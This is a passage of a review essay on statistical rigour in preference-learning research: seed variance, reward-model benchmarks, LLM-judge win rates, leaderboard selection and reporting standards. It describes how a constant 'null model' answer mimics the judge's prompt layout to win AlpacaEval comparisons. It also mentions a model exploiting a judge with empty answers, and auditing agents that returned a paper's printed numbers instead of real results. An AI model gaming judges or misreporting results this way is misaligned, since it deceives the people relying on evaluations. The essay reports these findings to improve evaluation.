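Some recent papers on new methods report repeated runs, but not always how much the results varied between them. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) states that its primary results are averages over three seeds, but its main tables give no standard deviations. On one mathematics test, its method scored 69.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 65.3% for ordinary DPO. The method also uses detailed scores from an AI judge, eight problem-solving strategies and corrected solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to a change in the loss.

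*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), modifies SimPO by changing how much each preference pair counts in training. For each batch of pairs, GAPO temporarily moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces the average gap between preferred and rejected answers. Pairs whose own gap shrinks a lot count less, on the theory that such fragile preferences are more likely to be wrong.

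Some evidence supports the theory. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random, reversed pairs made up 30% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs and 17% of the highest-weighted fifth.

GAPO was developed with seed 42. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was then trained with GAPO and with SimPO, using three new seeds, and scored by AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average of new seeds |
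|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 31.4 ± 1.4 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 33.9 | 34.3 | 35.3 | 34.5 ± 0.7 |

GAPO did better with every new seed, by 3.1 points on average. Treating the runs as two independent groups gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.9 points. If the seed fixes the same data order for both methods, comparing the runs in pairs is reasonable and narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 4.7 points.

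The paper's main table uses GAPO's score from seed 42, which is higher than all three new scores. In that table, GAPO leads by 3.6 points, half a point more than with the new seeds. The new runs correct this small example of how scores obtained during development overstate a method's performance.

Repeating the runs with new seeds can't correct for tuning on the test itself. Cho and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and this same model to try several sizes for the batch that determines the direction of the shift. GAPO's raw win rate, which doesn't adjust for answer length, was 38.7% with the size they chose and 35.7% with the smallest, compared with 34.8% for SimPO. Most of the lead therefore depends on a setting that might need retuning elsewhere. GAPO takes about twice as long per training step, but doubling SimPO's training raised its score only to 33.0, so extra computing time alone doesn't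 explain the difference.

These runs give good evidence that GAPO beats SimPO for this model, dataset and test. The evidence for the other three models in the paper is weaker because each score comes from one run. On two of them, GAPO leads the next-best method by 0.8 and 0.6 points, no more than the typical difference between two seeds.

The variation between seeds also helps judge the single runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues. If their AlpacaEval scores vary between seeds by about 1 point, roughly as these do, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 1.4 points, which is ORPO's lead over DPO. The average gap between the four pairwise and four pointwise methods on the same test was 5.1 points, about seven times its standard error.

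## Reward-model and chatbot benchmarks as measures of progress

Research on preference learning for language models relies on two kinds of benchmark. Reward-model benchmarks measure test accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Chatbot benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval, measure a win rate, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's. Accuracy is useful if it predicts how good a policy trained with the reward model will be, and a win rate is useful if people would agree with the judge. Retraining with new seeds can show that an AlpacaEval score is stable, but not that a higher score means better answers.

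### Picking answers and training a policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The paper also tests whether the benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven standard tests.

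The score predicted the results of RL training much less accurately. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but with labels reversed on purpose | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
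| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A matched reward model comes from the same line of models as the policy and is trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were built on a different model, and all three produced worse policies than any of the nine matched reward models did. The top scorer raised the policy's average score by 0.4 points, while a matched reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark raised it by 6.1.

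Differences in training data don't explain why a reward model can score higher on the benchmark yet train a worse policy. One matched reward model and two of the mismatched ones used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The matched model scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. The mismatched models scored 72.9 and 71.9, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8.

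Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but only because of the three models with reversed labels. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results is still 0.66.

Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RL training. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. It is unclear why matching base models matters so much. They found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, but did not show that this causes the poor training results.

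### The same accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before they choose an answer. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE-Preference. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests; the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

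They attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. For example, when a user writes that a presentation went terribly, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic answer to a clinical one because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. The choice counts as correct, but a policy trained on that reward can learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, compared each explanation with a reference explanation and judged the reasons unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices on HelpSteer3 and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

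Lai and colleagues report that plain accuracy hardly predicts the quality of the trained policy, while a stricter score, which counts a choice only if its reason is also sound, predicts it very well. But the correlations cover only seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. The table compares the published correlations with ones recalculated from the printed scores without RRM-32B.

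| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, all seven | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy did not reveal the one reward model that went badly wrong, but it ranked the others fairly well. The correlation of 0.37 is also imprecise because it is based on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9.

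The stricter score may itself be biased toward Gemini-3-Pro. That model wrote the reference explanations for two of the benchmarks, combined human reviews into references for the third, and judged whether other explanations matched these references. When tested as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks.

### Ranking errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why some errors don't matter in RL and others even help. In a simplified model with one prompt and unrelated answers, training changes the log-odds-like score behind each answer's probability at the rate

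$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward of the model's current answers. An answer with a below-average reward becomes less likely, so it makes little difference whether a reward model rates a bad answer slightly too low or far too low. Errors on answers that the model almost never writes also have little effect, because π(y) is close to zero.

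An error in the reward model can help when a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one. The table shows an example, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate of change, true rewards | Rate of change, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
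| Bad | 79% | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer gains probability about 17 times as fast as the excellent one. Soon the model writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the excellent answer has too little probability to catch up quickly. With the wrong reward, only the excellent answer gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the excellent one is rare enough at the start.

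They used this analysis to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every inferior answer still scores below the average reward of the policy's own answers. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, three times per pairing, and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

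Even the improved correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so none of these measures reliably identified the best reward model for a given policy.

### Using benchmarks to reject bad reward models

A benchmark that can't find the best reward model can still save time by rejecting bad ones. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, far less than an RL run. It gave very low scores to two of the three reward models with reversed labels, and one of these cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

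Experience from a large training project at Nvidia supports this use. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They found that reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually led to poor results after RL, but that the highest scorer did not always produce the best policy. They suspect that differences between scores above 90% mean little, and their own reward models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 92% and 95%. The smallest of these encouraged longer answers during RL, while the largest kept answer length much more stable.

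A strict cut-off could still reject useful reward models. Of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, the one that trained the best policy scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. A cut-off would also have accepted RRM-32B.

### Win rates and answer length

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500. Their judges tend to favour long answers and certain styles, so a training method can raise its win rate by making answers longer.

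AlpacaEval's designers introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. In simplified form, the correction fits

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,\ell)$$

where q is the model's advantage apart from length, ℓ is the difference in length and b measures how much the judge favours longer answers. Setting ℓ to zero gives the corrected rate. If q is 0.1 and extra length adds 0.3, the raw win rate is 60% and the corrected one is 52%.

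Arena-Hard has a similar style correction, and applying it can change which method looks best. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with their smallest reward model and tried several ways to keep training stable.

| Training method | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over answers | 48.7 | 46.6 |
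| Loss averaged over answers, with extreme rewards limited | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Limiting extreme rewards seems to raise the raw score by 2.1 points but lowers the style-controlled score by 0.8. Both differences are small for single training runs, and each run's score comes from its best checkpoint.

### A constant answer that wins

Correcting for length does not make a judge reliable. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that give the same answer to every prompt, which people would never prefer because it ignores the question. Plain attempts to persuade the judge, such as claiming that the answer meets every criterion, won less than 1% of comparisons.

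A different constant answer had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. It copied the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge treated part of it as a new task with two empty answers to compare. The judge tended to choose the first of two identical answers, and the text made that choice count as a win. Zheng and colleagues used automated search to improve the answer's opening, with public prompts instead of those in the benchmarks.

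The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and length control added almost ten points because the model's answer was short.

No ordinary preference method would produce this text by accident, so the result doesn't overturn the published comparisons between DPO and its successors. But it does show that a high win rate alone can't establish that answers are good. Ordinary training can also produce a model that exploits a judge, as it did with Oh and colleagues' Gemma-2B model and its empty answers.

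### Choosing which models a leaderboard shows

Chatbot Arena replaces the AI judge with people. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million such comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

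If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would make the highest score about 20 points too high on average. The organisers replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a company can still choose which version to release and hide the other scores.

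Basing the published score only on votes collected after release would remove the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version, just as rerunning a tuned method with new random seeds corrects its score. A company could still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes several figures. LMArena rejects the claim that private testing can add more than 100 points, arguing that the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It puts the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. This second disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' current text attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with only their weights released, a total of 38.6%.

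Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the organisers were reviewing some of the recommendations, including a fairer way to choose which models voters see, but denied that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage.

### Overfitted, noisy or measuring the wrong thing

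Noise is the easiest fault to measure. RewardBench 2 weights its six areas equally, although one has only 102 prompts and another has 495. For a leading reward model, the limited number of prompts alone gives the overall score a standard error of about 1 point. Neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often less than a point apart, so their order is uncertain.

New test prompts would not fix overfitting if they came from the same source as the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, so companies that receive more Arena data can gain an advantage on both. Testing whether such a model has also become more useful elsewhere requires prompts from another source.

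A lower score on a new benchmark can also have causes other than overfitting. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but they had to choose among four answers instead of two. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting when they compared scores on the two benchmarks, which agreed less closely for other groups' reward models than for their own. This suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the original.

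A benchmark with plenty of new prompts can still measure the wrong thing. Most reward-model benchmarks test which answer is better in general, but users often want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other is designed to ignore them. Human raters scored the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5, on average, for meeting those needs. The best reward model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

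That result is weaker evidence of poor personalisation than it seems, because the general-purpose reward models in the main test were not given the user's history, which they needed to infer that person's preferences. They could still do better than chance because raters also judged the rejected answers slightly less accurate, relevant and helpful. The test does show how much a reward model can miss when it scores answers without information about the user.

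## Reporting standards for reward learning research

Readers could spot many faults in published comparisons if papers reported more details of their experiments. Conferences and statisticians have asked machine learning researchers for these details since at least 2019, but their standards include little about preference labels.

### Checklists and how authors fill them in

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, encouraged authors to share their code, invited outsiders to reproduce accepted papers, and added a reproducibility checklist to the submission form. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that authors supplied code with 74.4% of final papers, up from less than half the year before.

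The checklist's effect was less obvious. In 87% of submissions, authors answered that they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but in 36% they answered that error bars did not apply to their results. Theory was the main subject of only 9% of submissions, so many of the papers in that 36% probably did contain experiments. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

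NeurIPS now rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, according to the instructions printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). But answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection in the version printed in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), and authors may leave out error bars if calculating them would take too much compute.

However, the guidance on error bars is sound. The copy in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to state which source of variation the bars capture and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors, and a warning against symmetric bars that extend beyond possible values. RUNE's success rate of 0.9 ± 0.14 would break that rule, because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

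In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) audited the answers to a similar checklist for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were empty or at most ten words long. Answers contradicted each other in 15.5% of main-track papers, although the abstract gives 6%. For example, some authors answered that they had not used or created any datasets or software, but also that they had documented them.

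Word count is a crude measure of quality, since readers can learn what they need to know from a sentence as short as "We trained each model once because of cost." There seems to be no comparable audit of RL papers. The closest evidence for preference learning is Muslimani and Taylor's survey of how many papers tested their methods on people.

Even a checklist filled in honestly and completely leaves many faults in place, because it mainly requires authors to disclose what they did. A paper could share its code, seeds and error bars and still use a dataset on which a constant reward works as well as a learned one.

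### Advice on designing experiments

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM with bootstrap intervals, along with a performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each level. The profile shows the failed runs that the IQM leaves out.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole experiment and demonstrates its advice on SAC, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses. The paper that introduced SAC compared it with the older DDPG on HalfCheetah, using five runs. When Patterson and colleagues followed that paper's description with 30 runs, SAC scored lower and varied more than published. They then found that several examples in the released code began training with 10,000 random actions, which the SAC paper had not mentioned. Adding these actions restored the average score, but the runs still varied more than in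 the SAC paper.

Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match to the published curve. This shows how much selecting seeds can change a graph, but not that SAC's developers did the same. With better settings, DDPG seemed to match or beat SAC when neither agent began with random actions.

They also advise giving both methods the same random choices where possible, so that some of the luck cancels out. This may not save many runs in deep RL, because Bjorck and colleagues found that a shared start hardly affects the final score there.

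Pairing works better when two finished language models answer the same questions, because both tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024) gives the standard error of the gap between models A and B in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the gap has a standard error of 1.41 points without pairing and 1 point with a ρ of 0.5. Pairing therefore halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of questions. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

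Miller also recommends calculating statistical power and correcting standard errors for related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from treating every question as independent. Preference pairs that share a prompt or a clip need the same correction. These standard errors measure uncertainty in the scores of models that are already trained, so a claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs.

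### A standard for reward learning

The table lists nine proposed requirements for papers that claim one preference method is better than another. Each is meant to prevent a fault that has appeared in published work.

| What to report | Fault it answers |
|---|---|
| A number of seeds chosen by a power calculation | With five runs per method, none of RUNE's 12 leads was significant |
| Every run's score, and an interval for the difference | Readers of the REED paper can't check two entries that seem to be swapped |
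| Baselines tuned with the same effort, then new seeds for all methods | Metcalf and colleagues tuned REED but left older methods' settings as published |
| All labels, including those spent on tuning | A modest search can use 27,000 labels to find settings for a 1,000-label run |
| Random queries and a constant reward as controls | Random questions often did as well as chosen ones, and agents did well on some D4RL datasets without a useful reward |
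| At least three feedback budgets | Meta-Reward-Net's lead shrank as the number of labels grew |
| The scores of new agents trained on the finished reward | On HalfCheetah, longer training helped the original agent but produced a worse reward for new ones |
| A check with human labels that covers at least two methods | One version of Preference Transformer did much worse with a program's labels than with people's |
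| Results on tasks held out until the end | Researchers develop and test most methods on the same few tasks |

Some of these rules exist elsewhere. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes equal tuning of baselines in its minimum standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when a study covers many algorithms and benchmarks. Authors can avoid much of that correction by naming one main comparison before running the experiment.

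Holding out tasks also makes it easier to count labels fairly. Researchers can tune every method on development tasks, where the true reward is known, and then keep the settings fixed on the held-out tasks. If the methods still work there, users don't need to search for settings themselves.

### A results statement that meets the standard

In this invented example, method A is a new PbRL method with its own rule for choosing questions. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

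> The main comparison, chosen in advance, was between method A and PEBBLE with 500 simulated labels, using normalised return averaged over three held-out tasks. In pilot runs, this average had a standard deviation of 0.12 between seeds, so detecting a gap of 0.10 takes at least 23 seeds per method. The experiment used 25. Method A scored 0.78 and PEBBLE 0.66, a difference of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19). The difference was 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) with 100 labels and 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) with 2,000. Both methods' settings came from searches over 20 combinations on three other tasks, with three seeds per combination. Each search used 90,000 labels. Method A scored 0.77 when its questions were chosen at random, and an agent trained on a constant reward scored 0.21. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored 0.70 for method A and 0.61 for PEBBLE, a difference of 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19). Three of method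 A's 75 new agents failed completely. On one task, each method also had eight runs with human labels, and a different person supplied the 500 labels for each run. Method A led by 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26). The accompanying data file lists the score of every run.

A typical abstract might report only that method A beats PEBBLE by 0.12. The full statement shows that the lead mostly disappears with 2,000 labels and that the rule for choosing questions contributes little or nothing. The human test is too small to confirm the lead, but its result is compatible with the simulated one.

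### A real paper measured against the standard

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) meet several of these requirements in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed, human-written reward. They tested it on four simulated tasks: controlling blood glucose, setting pandemic lockdown rules, directing traffic and watering tomatoes on a small grid.

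The original results averaged three seeds. The researchers later added six more for PBRR and four rival methods, and reported the interquartile mean (here, the average of the middle five of nine runs) with 95% bootstrap intervals. On three of the four tasks, the extra seeds covered fewer rounds of questions than the original experiment because computing power was limited.

PBRR significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round on every task except traffic control, and no rival significantly outperformed it once questioning had begun. Nine runs per method are a clear improvement on three, but they reliably detect only gaps of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Counting a win in any round also makes false wins more likely. A method with a 2.5% chance of a false win in each of ten independent rounds has a 22% chance of at least one. The real risk is smaller because successive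 rounds share data, and the researchers seem to require intervals that don't overlap, which is a strict test for a single round. Choosing one round in advance would have avoided the added risk from testing several.

The researchers tuned the competing methods fairly. They searched the same 48 combinations of reward-model settings for methods that learn a reward from scratch and for methods that learn a correction. They even used the true reward to choose how strongly to keep some competing methods close to a reference policy.

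The label count is less complete. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 simulated labels, depending on the task. The search for settings used additional comparisons, some of which included recordings of an agent trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their approach never uses privileged information, but a user with a new task would have no such agent to record.

In a useful control, the researchers also replaced the person's flawed reward with a randomly initialised network. PBRR then failed to reach near-optimal performance on the grid, which suggests that its success there depends on information in the person's reward. A program generated all the preference labels, so the paper would still need a test with people. It would also need held-out tasks, because the researchers chose settings separately for each of the four tasks.

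### Computing costs and exploratory work

The hypothetical study needs about 1,200 training runs. The comparison at three budgets takes 450, tuning takes 360, the two controls take 150 and retraining takes another 150. Training agents on the true reward, which is needed to normalise the scores, takes 75, and the human test takes 16. A conventional comparison of two methods on three tasks, with five seeds each, takes 30.

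Authors can run fewer experiments if they make narrower claims. If they limit their conclusion to 500 labels, they can skip the other two label budgets and save 300 runs. They can skip retraining if they don't claim that the reward is reusable.

Small laboratories may still find the standard too expensive. Patterson and colleagues compare their situation to animal research, where a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research instead of running the experiment on that rat. This is right for comparisons, because an underpowered study can mislead people however small its budget. But it could push small groups towards toy problems whose results may not carry over to robots or language models.

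Clearly labelling weak evidence is an alternative that requires fewer resources. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, tags every number with the type of evidence behind it and links to a record of the run that produced it. One of Verma's rankings, based on 36 test samples, changed when the test grew to 500. A reader who had seen the original sample size would have known to treat the first ranking with caution.

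Reporting standards should differ for exploratory work. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a claim about how an algorithm behaves. A single run is enough to demonstrate that people can teach a simulated robot a backflip, but not that one method needs fewer labels than another to do so, so a demonstration should not make that comparison.

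Authors could also fill in a new checklist by rote. Jinnath and Zhao suggest forms that block contradictory answers and a minimum word count for explanations. Blocking contradictions would help, but authors can easily pad an explanation to reach the minimum. A required file of per-run scores is harder to fill in carelessly and easier to check. A conference could automatically recalculate the intervals and flag runs with identical results, which would have exposed the seed error in Li's language model experiments.

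### AI agents as replicators

AI agents can now do part of this checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial at STAI-X 2026. For each table and figure in 36 papers, authors stated which command should reproduce it and how closely the result should match. One agent then inspected and ran the code for up to 30 minutes per item, and another reviewed the evidence. People approved every complaint before it reached the authors.

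The agents produced fresh results for 48 of the 133 tables and figures, in some cases from a reduced version of the experiment. The other 85 attempts failed, but in 68 of them the agents judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for example because the full experiment would take too long. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases.

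Repeat audits of those ten papers took a median of 40 minutes each. The agents' judgements varied between repeats; they requested author action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 items. When the agents received blank author checklists, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. The authors' explanations may have prevented mistaken complaints, or they may have persuaded the agents to drop valid ones. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which rewriting the authors' explanations, but not the papers, made an AI assistant's evaluations more favourable.

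They also report that organisers of a reproduction effort at the ICML 2026 conference withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. In another study, agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper.

Agents could already make several requirements of the proposed standard easier to check. They can recalculate intervals, compare the settings in the code with those in the paper, and look for random seeds that have no effect. Retraining takes more computing time than the agents used in the initial audit at STAI-X, where their commands ran for 6.34 hours in total, or about three minutes per table or figure. An agent can save a researcher days of setting up old software, but it doesn't reduce the computing time needed for 25 training runs.

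Rerunning a paper's original code repeats any mistakes in it, as Pineau and colleagues point out, so reimplementing the method from its description is a stronger test. They cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers that succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors did not reply. The gap suggests that papers often leave out details that replicators need, though authors with sound results may also have been more willing to help.

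### When a result supports a claim about safety

A false claim that one method beats another mostly wastes researchers' time. A company that relies on a false result to argue that its system is safe may harm people outside research, so evidence for safety claims must meet further requirements.

The first standard is to report the worst runs. With nine runs, the interquartile mean (IQM) discards the worst two, which in the glucose task could be the agents that harm the simulated patient.

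A clean record also needs an interval. If none of n independently trained agents fails, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a study tests nine agents and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% requires testing 299 agents with no failures. For the same reason, finding no significant increase in harm is weak evidence of safety. Researchers should state the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

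A company deploys one trained agent, but most papers evaluate the algorithm used to train it. Patterson and colleagues compare this to the difference between one rat and its subspecies. An algorithm can perform well on average across seeds and still produce some bad agents, so the deployed agent needs its own tests.

Tests of a learned reward should include more optimisation than the developers plan to use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on their repaired rewards and got near-optimal results in glucose control, traffic and pandemic management. When they continued training well beyond the number of steps used during repair, the glucose agents got worse. The researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during repair. Developers who base a safety argument on such a reward would have to state that limit and explain what prevents anyone from exceeding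 it.
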